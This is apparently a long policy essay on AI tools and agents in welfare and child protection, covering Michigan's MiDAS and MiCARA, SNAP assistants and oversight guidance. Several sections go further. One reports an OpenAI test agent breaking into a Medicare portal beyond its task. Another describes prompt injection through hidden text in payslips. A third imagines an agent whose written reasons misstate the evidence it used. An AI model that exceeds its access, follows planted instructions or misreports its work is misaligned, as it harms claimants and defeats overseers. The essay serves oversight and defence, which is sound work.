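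The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments, most of which are honest mistakes, but it leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly refuses. Suppose a caseworker has 100 doubtful applications, 70 of them from eligible households. Approving all 100 would count as 30 errors, while refusing all 100 would count as none, despite the 70 wrong refusals. A state could therefore lower its error rate with a tool that makes staff too suspicious.

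### Which of these tools are agents?

| What the software may do | Example | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions | A tool that explains SNAP rules to caseworkers | Barely: it looks things up but does not act on a case |
| Transcribe or draft | Notes of a social worker's visit, letters to claimants | Usually not |
| Read files and flag errors | Michigan's review of food benefit cases | Not as the state describes it |
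| Fill in forms | An assistant in Riverside County, California | Yes, but a person approves the result |
| Change a case or decide it | Michigan's former unemployment fraud system | No: it followed fixed rules |

In May 2026 Code for America (2026), a non-profit that builds technology for public services, announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic. Their first product, the SNAP Policy Navigator, connects Anthropic's model Claude to federal, state and county rules. A caseworker can ask how a change in a client's income affects the benefit and get a plain-language answer with sources and suggested next steps. In GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026), Jana Rhyu of Code for America says that the tool explains policy and the caseworker decides eligibility.

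Citing sources is a useful safeguard if caseworkers have time to open them, but it doesn't help much when the question is incomplete. SNAP has special rules for households with an elderly or disabled member, so a caseworker who forgets to mention an elderly grandmother could get an answer that is correct for other households but not for hers. The announcement gave no accuracy figures. The partners also plan tools to review eligibility documents and draft letters to recipients, where a mistake could reach a claimant more directly.

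The California assistant fits the term "agent" better. While a caseworker talks to a family, it searches the organisation's databases and fills in the benefit application. Nava, a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit Amplifi built it. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* reports that about a dozen staff at the Riverside County Children and Families Commission are testing it. They use it to help families apply for benefits, not to investigate reports of abuse.

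The assistant first lists the missing information so the family can start looking for it. It then marks each field it has filled in and explains where the answer came from. The caseworker corrects and approves the form. Nava hid the running display of the assistant's steps because it distracted staff from the family, but staff can still open it. This seems a fair compromise as long as the marks on the form are easy to check.

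Staff like Nava's form-filling assistant, but the pilot has reported only their feedback, not measured results. Even a small error rate matters on a long form. If an assistant fills in 40 fields and has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, about a third of its forms will contain at least one mistake. People make mistakes on forms too, so Nava should compare the assistant's approved forms with ones that staff filled in by hand.

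### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

Michigan has already had a disaster with automated benefit decisions. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for discrepancies between employers' records and unemployment claims. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed "logic trees", sets of rules that the agency had written.

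When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the software classified them as having deliberately lied. It did the same for certain answers, even if the person had written that the mistake was unintentional. It could not assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

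The software then issued a demand for the money plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the person did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the software had their tax refunds intercepted. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages.

Some of the discrepancies were not real. *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an earlier opinion in the same lawsuit, describes how MiDAS spread a person's quarterly income evenly across every week, much as Robodebt did with annual income.

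MiDAS examined claims up to six years old, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, so many people had no reason to expect a questionnaire. Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave the lawsuit its name, stopped claiming in June 2013. The following May, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she did not answer. A year later the agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

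A human examiner had opened the case against Cahoo, but staff who decided fraud cases used the same logic trees as the software, so they would also treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. CSG, a consultancy, had advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's recommendations. But it had also advised the agency to end its staff's reluctance to find fraud, and wanted a manager to approve any decision that differed from the software's. Examiners would therefore have had good reason to agree with the software even under the review CSG proposed.

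### How many accusations were wrong?

Michigan's auditor general reviewed 22,000 fraud findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud, according to News From The States' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). InsuranceNewsNet applies the 93% figure to findings that no human had reviewed. The figure is the share of fraud accusations that were wrong, not MiDAS's error rate across all unemployment claims.

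The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. It reversed 85% of the accusations and refunded $20.8 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). If the same share applied to people, the agency wrongly accused about 42,000 of them, close to the usual estimate of 40,000. Some may still have owed money because they accidentally misreported their pay, but an honest mistake should not lead to a fraud penalty.

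Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. By then, some people had lost homes and cars (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). More than 1,000 went bankrupt, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). To settle an earlier lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collections and review the fraud findings.

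The State of Michigan (2022) announced a separate $20 million class action settlement in October 2022. A state Supreme Court ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) puts their number at about 3,200, or roughly one in twelve of those wrongly accused. The settlement averages about $6,250 per person before lawyers' fees.

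In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, a federal appeals court held that two supervisors at the agency were not liable because they had not broken any clearly established law in the cases of the four remaining plaintiffs. These plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before the state took their money. A process can apparently satisfy a court on these points even if it produces false accusations on a large scale.

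### What does Michigan do differently now?

Michigan's health and human services department now has a tool called the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which reads SNAP cases before a caseworker approves them. It combines AI with written rules and runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. The department says that MiCARA only flags possible problems and that the eligibility specialist makes every decision.

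This improves on MiDAS because a flag prompts a caseworker to check the case instead of serving as a fraud finding. The flag also comes before the state has paid, so it should not leave a family with an old debt. Michigan has also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. But a caseworker can still refuse a food benefit because of a mistaken flag without accusing anyone of fraud.

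The evidence that MiCARA works is thin. In March 2026 David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that MiCARA had completed 17,500 reviews in three months and caught more than $150,000 in potential errors. Michigan Public attributes that sum to about 1,500 of the reviews, or about $100 per review. Blake attributes it to all 17,500, or less than $9 per review. The department has not disclosed how many of these potential errors were wrongly flagged.

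Knezek also said that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although the federal error rate doesn't measure fraud. The department's managers should be careful with that word, because officials in the Netherlands who confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud treated families much more harshly.

The federal Food and Nutrition Service requires states to get its approval before they use machine learning to assess SNAP benefits. They must explain how they will monitor the tool's accuracy and audit its individual actions when somebody appeals. On 30 July 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, a civil rights group, asked for those documents in *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026). It also asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output, and how accurate the tool is for people with limited English.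 If Michigan followed the federal rule, it should already have some of the answers.

The department tells applicants that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes". Few people would guess from this that an AI system reads their case.

Conventional software still makes mistakes in Michigan. In 2025 an error in the state's benefits system cost Marie Noon her Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, although she was eligible. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that she needed months to get the decision reversed. Although Noon is a former bank manager and comfortable with technology, she wanted to give up several times.

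### What other states are buying

States are spending millions of dollars on "untested" AI systems to look for SNAP errors, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). Nevada paid about $1 million for a tool from the software company SAS that scores possible errors by risk so that staff can check the most likely ones first. SAS reported that the tool helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. At that rate, the overpayments found would exceed the tool's price within eight months. Most of the direct savings would go to the federal government, however, because it still pays for the benefits.

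Nevada says the tool has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. The state can know this only if someone rechecks a sample of denied cases. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same technology and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida has set aside $4 million for machine learning, which seven members of Congress called "relatively unproven".

An older case in Arkansas shows how little a state may know about an algorithm it buys. Arkansas used one to set hours of home care under Medicaid, and thousands of people lost hours. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued over it, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked. The state had not estimated the size of the cuts either.

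In the same Axios article, *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, Code for America's chief executive, Amanda Renteria, suggests trying a tool in small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. This is good advice, but a drop in SNAP eligibility will be hard to attribute to the tool. GovExec reports that participation had already fallen by more than 3 million people across 36 states by January 2026, after the new law passed. A state should therefore introduce the tool in randomly chosen counties and compare them with the rest.

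### Notes and letters in child protection

In child protection, software that drafts text is probably more useful than software that fills in forms, because social workers spend so much time recording visits. Some British councils use tools that transcribe a social worker's conversation with a family and draft the case note. These tools can give social workers more time with families, but language models can misstate what someone said or add something nobody said.

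Suppose a child says that her stepfather "used to shout at Mum", but the draft reads "shouts at her mother". The social worker, late for the next visit, approves it. Six months later a colleague reads that the shouting is continuing and treats this as a reason for a more intrusive investigation. The opposite error, recording a current danger as past, could leave the child unprotected. If the agency uses a risk score based on its records, a mistaken note could eventually affect that too.

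Tired social workers writing from memory also make mistakes, so a few bad AI notes don't show that the tool is worse. The agency should compare a random sample of approved AI notes with the recordings, and do the same for notes social workers wrote themselves. It should count errors that could change a decision separately from spelling mistakes. It will need to keep some recordings long enough to check them, with the family's knowledge and strict limits on access. Parents and older children should also be able to read the notes and correct them.

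### Does any agency let an agent act alone?

No welfare or child protection agency appears to have announced that it lets an AI agent change or decide a case without an official's approval. This is only weak evidence that none does, because agencies do not always disclose their use of automation. The ACLU of Michigan learned about the state's SNAP tool from Knezek's testimony to the senators, and most of the agencies that Australia's information commissioner examined did not say on their websites whether they automated decisions.

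An official's approval may also be little more than a formality. MiDAS could open a case, decide it and collect the money, and it was not an AI agent, so an agency can remove people from the process without advanced technology.

### When claimants use AI too

People can also use AI to deal with agencies. A chatbot can explain a refusal letter, find the rule behind it and draft an appeal in a few minutes. Without that help, a claimant might need a lawyer, or a few free hours and the confidence to do the work alone.

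In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (August 2026), Schmitz, Hammond and Chan examined whether requests caused by AI agents are overwhelming public services. They define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that puts a service under substantial strain. They used language models to help scan 13 areas of government in 12 countries and identified 2,288 services to consider. A human reviewer checked every case before it entered the dataset.

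Eighty-four possible cases from 11 jurisdictions met the criteria for inclusion, and nine of those cases were in benefits and social protection. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source linking the change to AI. Government officials made that link in 58 cases.

Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show that AI caused the surges. Policy and the economy also affect demand, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in 2022. But they argue that officials in so many places are unlikely to have independently made the same mistake of attributing the surges to AI. This argument is not fully convincing, because officials read the same news about AI, and it is easier to blame a backlog on chatbots than on a shortage of staff. However, the study probably missed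 cases, because an AI-written answer in a short form field looks like one written by a person.

The term "agentic" also overstates the AI's role in most of these cases. In 87% of them, a language model helped write text, and people nearly always handled the rest of the process themselves. The study found no clear sign yet of more advanced agents, such as ones that navigate government websites on their own.

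Some of the clearest examples come from Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits. Some of these courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and attribute much of the rise to AI-generated claims. Some letters were more than 4,000 pages long. People now contest refusals more often, but there is no evidence that they are more likely to win.

When appeals become longer as well as more numerous, the workload for review staff grows faster than the number of appeals. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 appeals a month and each takes three hours to review. If each reviewer works 140 hours a month, the agency needs about 21 reviewers. If appeals rise by 55% and each takes 20% longer, it needs about 40. With only 21 reviewers, it would have less than two hours for each appeal instead of the 3.6 hours needed.

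The extra appeals could also get more wrong decisions corrected. In the earlier example of 600 wrong decisions about people who speak little English, only one in fifty people appealed, so the agency corrected 12 decisions. If a chatbot in their own language raised the appeal rate to one in five, the agency would correct 120.

But a surge of hopeless appeals would lower the share of appeals that succeed, as publicity can. An agency that does not also track how many of its decisions it later changes could then miss a fault.

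Governments can respond quickly by making it harder to apply or appeal, for example by charging fees or requiring in-person appointments. They had taken such measures in 14 of the 84 cases. Schmitz and colleagues expect these measures to work but warn that they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Many places also ban fees for welfare applications.

In another 21 cases, governments introduced AI tools of their own, for instance to detect fake medical certificates in Brazilian disability claims. Schmitz and colleagues would rather have governments prepare the most exposed services, partly with digital identity checks that make it easier to limit how many requests one person can send. For appeals, an agency could also replace the blank text box with a short form for naming the fact or rule it got wrong. This would shorten the 4,000-page letters and help people who have no chatbot,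 but the form would still need space for problems the agency did not anticipate.

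## What changes for oversight when the system is an agent?

Robodebt and MiDAS put every case through the same fixed steps. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so an agency has to oversee both the result and how the agent reaches it. No welfare agency is known to let an agent raise debts on its own, so the following case is fictional.

Dana earns A$1,400 a fortnight cleaning hotel rooms for the first 10 fortnights of the financial year. The hotel then lets her go, and she claims a benefit for the remaining 16 fortnights. In one of those, the hotel calls her back for a few shifts, and she forgets to report the A$300 it pays her. The tax office's record shows only that the hotel paid her A$14,300 over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, as in the earlier Robodebt example, the agency has overpaid her by 0.5 × (300 − 100) = A$100.

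The agent finds that Dana reported none of the A$14,300 and tries to explain the gap. Her file contains a rent form, dated six weeks into her claim, that still names the hotel as her employer because she copied the answer from an older form. The agent infers that she worked there for 13 fortnights, the last three while on the benefit. It divides the A$14,300 by 13 to get A$1,100 a fortnight, then calculates a debt of 3 × 0.5 × (1,100 − 100) = A$1,500. The agent writes to Dana, gets no answer, records the debt and starts taking money out of her payments.

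Robodebt's averaging would have given an income of A$550 a fortnight all year and a debt of 16 × 0.5 × (550 − 100) = A$3,600. The agent's answer is closer but still 15 times too high. The error may also be harder to spot, because the answer appears to come from evidence about Dana instead of a crude average.

### What the agency needs at each step

| Step | What can go wrong | What the record must contain | Can the agency undo it? | Must a person approve it? |
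|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the gap | The records belong to two people, or she earned the money before her claim | Both figures, their dates and how the software matched them | Yes, by closing the case | No, but staff should check a sample |
| Search records | The agent opens files it doesn't need | Every file it opened, including those it did not use | No, though staff can delete copies | Only for files outside a fixed list |
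| Infer dates | The agent treats a copied form as proof | The source of each date, with guesses labelled as guesses | Yes, until a later step relies on the date | Yes, before a guess affects any payment |
| Write to the claimant | The letter goes to an old address or accuses an honest person | The exact text, proof of delivery and any reply | Only partly, with a correction | Yes, if it alleges an overpayment; no, for a standard request for payslips |
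| Calculate the debt | The earnings are wrong or the rule is out of date | Each input, its source and the version of the rule | Yes, until the agency sends the bill | Yes |
| Start recovery | The deductions leave too little for rent | The legal power, the official's name and every deduction | It can return the money but not a lost home | Yes, and an official should start it |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also recommends that a person approve acts that are irreversible or have serious consequences. One of its examples is Dayos, an automation company that uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without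 an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and it doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. By the same tests, a welfare agency could let an agent ask for a payslip without approval, but would leave any decision to take money from someone's benefit entirely to staff.

Mistakes in the search are easy to overlook because they may not change the debt. An agent looking for Dana's employment dates could open her medical certificates or a former partner's child support file. Services Australia holds information on about 27.5 million people through Medicare, Centrelink and child support, according to ANAO, the national audit office. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the agency had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols and had not fully implemented the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations on data matching. Between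 July 2019 and June 2025, the agency dealt with 27% of confirmed data breaches in the required time. An agency with these problems should fix them before it lets software choose which records to open.

### How an agent could do better than Robodebt

The same agent could have reached the right answer by asking the hotel for a payslip for every fortnight. It would have found earnings of A$300 in one fortnight of the claim and none in the other 15, and calculated a debt of A$100. Officers made this kind of enquiry before Robodebt, but the department stopped to save labour. An agent can send and chase thousands of requests cheaply and read payslips in many layouts. It could also accept a phone photo of a payslip from Dana and write to her in her first language. Employers would have to do some of the work, and the agent would get no reply from a hotel that had closed.

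Whether the agent does this depends on the goal it is given. If the goal is to resolve as many income gaps as possible, guessing plausible dates closes the case faster than waiting a month for payroll staff. A better goal is to establish what Dana earned in each fortnight and, if the agent can't, to pass the case to an officer without raising a debt. But a department that wanted quick savings could just as easily tell an agent to accept an average.

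The agency also has to decide what the agent should do when someone doesn't reply. IMDA recommends that an agent not act when the human who must approve the action is unreachable. The same rule should apply when Dana doesn't answer a letter, because Robodebt treated an unanswered letter as permission to use average income.

### Errors along a chain of actions

Suppose a case like Dana's takes 20 steps, and the agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right. It would get all 20 right in about 82% of cases (0.99²⁰), so about 18% would contain at least one error. At 20,000 cases a week, roughly Robodebt's rate in late 2016, about 3,600 would be faulty. To get every step right in 99% of cases, the agent could make only about one error in 2,000 steps, a reliability of 99.95% per step.

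In practice, the steps are not independent. An agent may discover at step 12 that a date from step 5 is impossible and correct it, which would make the total better than 18%. It may also misread one hotel chain's payslips in the same way for every employee. Many errors will be harmless, such as a misspelt street name, so the 18% illustrates the risk of long sequences of steps but does not predict how many debts will be wrong.

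A risk score gives an official one result to question. An agent that infers the wrong date from the rent form repeats it in the letter to Dana, the debt calculation and the recovery notice. An official who opens the file at the end sees three documents that agree, although all three rely on the same guess. The agency should therefore have an official check the date as soon as the agent infers it, when there is only one form to look at.

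Using several agents together can introduce new errors, such as conflicting actions. IMDA gives the example of a customer service agent that offers refunds while a revenue agent blocks them. In a benefits agency, the agent that answers Dana's questions might give her until Friday to send a payslip, while the debt agent closes her case on Wednesday.

### The same facts can lead to different actions

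Unlike a rule-based system, an agent may treat identical cases differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and an early difference can change the steps that follow. Suppose the agent asks the employer for payslips in 95% of runs and guesses the dates in the other 5%. If 10,000 people have the same facts as Dana, the agent will guess the dates for about 500 of them, and no one could tell them why.

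A tester who runs Dana's case once has a 95% chance of seeing only the good behaviour, and needs about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the guess at least once. IMDA recommends running the same case repeatedly, and also running it with small changes to the inputs. This makes testing much more expensive for an agency than it was for written rules, because each fictional claimant requires dozens of tests.

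The agency also has to keep different records. An auditor can check a rule-based system by rerunning last year's decision, but an agent may take a different route the second time and reach a different answer, so rerunning it doesn't show what happened to Dana. The agency has to save the original chain: each file the agent opened, each tool it used, what came back and what it did next. IMDA wants nobody to be able to delete the logs of problem cases.

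The agent's behaviour can also change after approval if its supplier replaces the underlying language model while keeping the same contract and product name. Suppose the new model is cheaper to run but guesses the dates in 20% of runs instead of 5%. At 20,000 cases a week, the agent would guess the dates in 4,000 cases instead of 1,000.

The contract should therefore fix the model version and require notice of any change, and the agency should repeat its tests before accepting a new version. IMDA suggests that a model update may need a full governance review, while a small wording change in the agent's instructions may not. Suppliers retire old models and updates may repair security faults, so an agency can't refuse updates forever and needs enough testers to keep up with them.

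### Documents that carry instructions

An agent that reads payslips is exposed to prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them as if they came from the agency. A payslip could contain white text on a white background telling the agent to mark the case as resolved or send the file to an outside address. The claimant may not have put it there. Dana, for example, might have downloaded a payslip template from a website that somebody else had tampered with.

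IMDA describes a trial in which Google and three Singaporean government bodies tested this kind of attack. They tested chatbots using agents that operate a web browser much as a person does. When a malicious chatbot included instructions in its answers, the agent sometimes went to arbitrary web addresses.

One defence is to divide the work. A program with no access to case files or email reads the payslip and may return only an employer, two dates and an amount. An instruction such as "Close this case" written in the payslip doesn't fit any of these fields, so the program can't pass it on. It can still pass on a false amount, but people could forge payslips long before agents existed, and officers already know how to check a suspicious one by phoning the employer.

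### Limits that do not depend on the agent

Written instructions are a weak way to keep an agent within bounds. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that no welfare agency had deployed broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Stone's *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026), OpenAI had given the agent a question about Australian spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After it failed to get non-public data from another health body, it got the portal's server to run its commands without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

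OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said nobody believed it had accessed personal information at that stage. The incident shows that an ordinary request for a figure can end in unauthorised access, although one incident with a test model can't show how often an agency's own agent would do something similar. If the agency wants to keep an agent out of Dana's medical file, the database should block the agent's requests for it, whatever the agent's instructions say.

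The incident also shows the limits of keeping logs. OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later, in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. Services Australia staff then took almost 36 hours to read OpenAI's email. In those 84 days, a debt agent working at Robodebt's pace could handle 240,000 cases.

A columnist in CDO Magazine recommends placing a fixed set of rules between the agent and the official record. The agent proposes an action, and ordinary software rejects it if it breaks a law, a policy or a spending limit. In Dana's case, the rule could be that no debt may enter the system without a payslip for every fortnight it covers. The software would then keep the A$1,500 debt off her account, however confidently worded the agent's explanation was. This is probably the most useful safeguard an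 agency can build, but it depends on the agency choosing the right rule, and Robodebt's managers would have written one that accepted averaged income.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Agents can write out their reasoning, but IMDA warns that this text may not faithfully explain what the agent did. It therefore may not solve the problem that Dutch officials had with unexplained risk scores. Dana's agent might write "employment dates confirmed from employer records" when its log shows that it opened only the rent form. An official who reads only the explanation will probably approve the debt, which they would not do if they read the log.

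The written reasoning still helps engineers find faults. In the same Singaporean trial, testers gave an agent a person's details, some of them irrelevant, and had it fill in an application for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included the irrelevant details. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes described them as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to use everything it received, and these two faults need different fixes.

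When a decision affects someone's money, the agency should base its explanation on the documents, amounts and section of the act recorded in the log. Software can compare each factual claim in the agent's summary with the files the agent opened, and stop the case if they don't match. A named official then has to adopt the reasons as their own. Otherwise, Dana could use her appeal to argue against a paragraph that had nothing to do with why she got the bill.

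### Who decided, and under what power?

When a fixed program makes decisions under Australian social security law, a lawyer can read its rules in advance and say whether the law allows them. How the law applies is less clear when the program chooses its own method. Dana's debt depended on the agent treating the rent form as proof of employment, but no official chose that method and no rule required it.

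Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call the wider problem a "legal attribution gap". Current technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not under what legal authority it acted, whether anyone validly granted that authority or who is responsible. They propose a register that ties every agent to an identified legal person. Software would check each act against the relevant law when the agent attempts it, and the agent's authority could be withdrawn at any time. They list empirical validation among the open questions, so nobody yet knows whether the proposal would work.

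A register would help most when agents from several organisations act on one another. It would have done little about Robodebt, where everyone knew which department was responsible and the method was unlawful. For a single agency, a simpler measure may be enough, in which lawyers list each act the agent may perform, with the section of the law that permits it, and the software blocks everything else. Weighing conflicting evidence about Dana's dates should stay off the list, because it calls for an official's judgement.

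### One-off approval in German agencies

An agency that approves an agent once, before launch, will miss a later model update or a new kind of attack. One-off approval nevertheless seems to be normal in Germany, according to Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. They interviewed six officials from six agencies, of which three were federal, two state and one municipal. From earlier research they also drew up five tasks that an agency must manage if it uses agents:

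- Divide responsibility between the departments whose systems and staff the agent involves.
- Keep the agent's activity visible, through a record of each agent and live monitoring.
- Evaluate the whole system on its real task before launch, and compare it with how staff do the work.
- Protect it against attacks, including attempts to extract data.
- Have independent auditors check the rest, although no established method for auditing agents exists yet.

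The officials described oversight that fits these tasks poorly. It was well developed mostly where the law required it, as with data protection, and only one of the six mentioned a body with formal authority over AI. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility could veto a project, but they got involved when a team came to them about a new project, new data or a new feature, and their involvement generally ended once they approved it.

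Relations between project teams and these units were often adversarial. Some interviewees cut back their projects before showing them to the units. This may avoid real risks, but it also hides ideas from the people best placed to judge them. Staff outside the digital departments had few technical skills and heavy workloads, and they saw overseeing an imperfect tool as one more burden. Projects went better where legal, technical and operational staff sat on the same steering team.

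Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents make three familiar problems worse: oversight has to be continuous, staff need new skills, and departments have to coordinate more closely because an agent works across their boundaries. They want a central unit to coordinate, with much of the daily supervision moving to the departments that use the agent. For the tools, they recommend separate views for technical experts and caseworkers, screens designed with the caseworkers, and a human fallback for old systems and paper files that the software can't fully monitor.

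There are strong reasons to move supervision closer to the work. At 20 steps a case and 20,000 cases a week, Dana's agency would have 400,000 actions a week to oversee, too many for a central committee to discuss. A debt officer who has seen a few hotel payslips would also notice a misread one sooner than a data protection lawyer would. But the study found that these officers are already overloaded, and it warns that the agent may influence the judgement of the people supervising it. If the agency asks officers to supervise the agent without giving them extra time, it repeats the mistake of Poland's job centres.

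The evidence is thin for such broad conclusions. Interviews with six people can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. All six came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most officials. The interviews were about how agencies oversee their existing digital projects, and the conclusions about AI agents are inferred from them. Schmitz and colleagues add that the findings may not apply outside Germany and that the study did not cover the private firms that supply and maintain the technology.

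### What the new guidance offers

Singapore's government launched its framework in January 2026 as guidance for organisations in general, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. It is the most detailed of the recent guides, and it acknowledges that people cannot watch everything an agent does at scale. It calls for alerts when an agent behaves unusually, and it treats very fast approvals or very few rejections as signs that human reviewers have stopped paying attention.

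The American guide is closer to Dana's situation because it addresses state and local agencies. The Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) sets out four principles: a clear purpose with a measure of success, oversight by a named owner, reduction of known risks, and an audit trail that people can use. It is meant for people who build agents for non-experts, such as agents that help people apply for benefits. A US government website recommends it to agencies that pay cash assistance to poor families, partly to help them decide where human review remains essential. The playbook calls its recommendations "goals to strive for" and lets a small team leave some unmet if the team records which ones and why. That is too lenient for an agent that can take money, though it is realistic for a chatbot that explains forms.

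The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026), made up of officials from several governments, also takes the view in *Governing with agentic AI* that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it. The group aims to find out what governing with agents should look like in practice. So far this is a research agenda, and it does not yet provide a procedure that a benefits office could follow.

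Only parts of Singapore's advice have been tried in practice. In the social assistance part of the trial with Google, the agent filled in applications but did not judge them or collect debts. Singapore's government technology agency introduced coding assistants in stages, starting with its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies. The other examples are mostly companies' accounts of their own products. The Urban Institute plans to revise its playbook as it gains experience with agents. No published study seems to compare agencies that follow any of this guidance with agencies that don't.

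It is also risky to assume that experience with password resets or coding applies to benefits. Rystrøm and colleagues found that, in 41% of the highly cited papers they examined on AI in government, the conclusions were broader than the system studied could support.

### When to let an agent act

An agency should give an agent permission for one kind of act at a time, such as asking an employer for payslips that cover the claim. Permission to "review debts" is too broad to test. Before the agent sends payslip requests itself, a lawyer should identify the legal power to make them, and the software should block every other message. The agency should also put hidden instructions in test payslips to check whether the agent follows them, and run each test case many times.

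The agent should start by drafting requests that officers check and send. A high approval rate in this period is weak evidence that the drafts are correct, because officers may be approving them without reading them. The agency can test this by mixing in drafts with deliberate mistakes and withdrawing them before they are sent. Suppose officers correct 2% of the agent's own drafts and catch 20 of 50 planted mistakes. If they miss real mistakes at the same rate, about 5% of the agent's drafts were wrong. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to see than real ones, but the agency will still learn whether officers are checking the drafts. Officers should also handle a random share of cases without the agent, so that the agency can compare the results.

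If the requests go well in a few hundred cases, the agency can let the agent send them without approval and test the next type of action. Reminders and appointment letters are reasonable candidates. Paying people money they are owed might be another, since a mistake usually costs the agency more than the claimant, provided the agency does not demand the money back later. Officials should still be the ones to allege an overpayment, impose a debt and start recovery. In Dana's case, an agent that has collected and sorted the payslips has already saved most of the work, so the agency would gain very little by letting it take the final step.

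The agency should take away an agent's permission to act if any of these things happens:

- It gets past a limit or uses a file that it had no authority to open.
- Its log is missing, or contradicts the reasons it gave.
- The supplier changes the model before the agency has tested the new version.
- A tribunal or lawyer finds that one of its acts is unlawful.
- Its error rate, in a random sample or for one group of claimants, exceeds a limit the agency set before launch.

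Withdrawing an agent is harder than switching off a risk score, which officials can ignore. When an agent stops, some people have just received a letter, others have sent payslips that nobody has read, and others face a deadline within days. Staff must cancel the agent's passwords, stop any letters and deductions waiting to go out, suspend every deadline and assign each open case to an officer. If the agent takes on 20,000 cases a week and each lasts six weeks, 120,000 cases will be unfinished when it stops.

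The agency should limit the agent's open cases to the number its officers could take over at once. If 30 officers could each take over 40 cases, the limit is 1,200. Those officers also need to keep working some cases from start to finish themselves, because IMDA warns that staff can lose the skills to do a job by hand once agents take it over.
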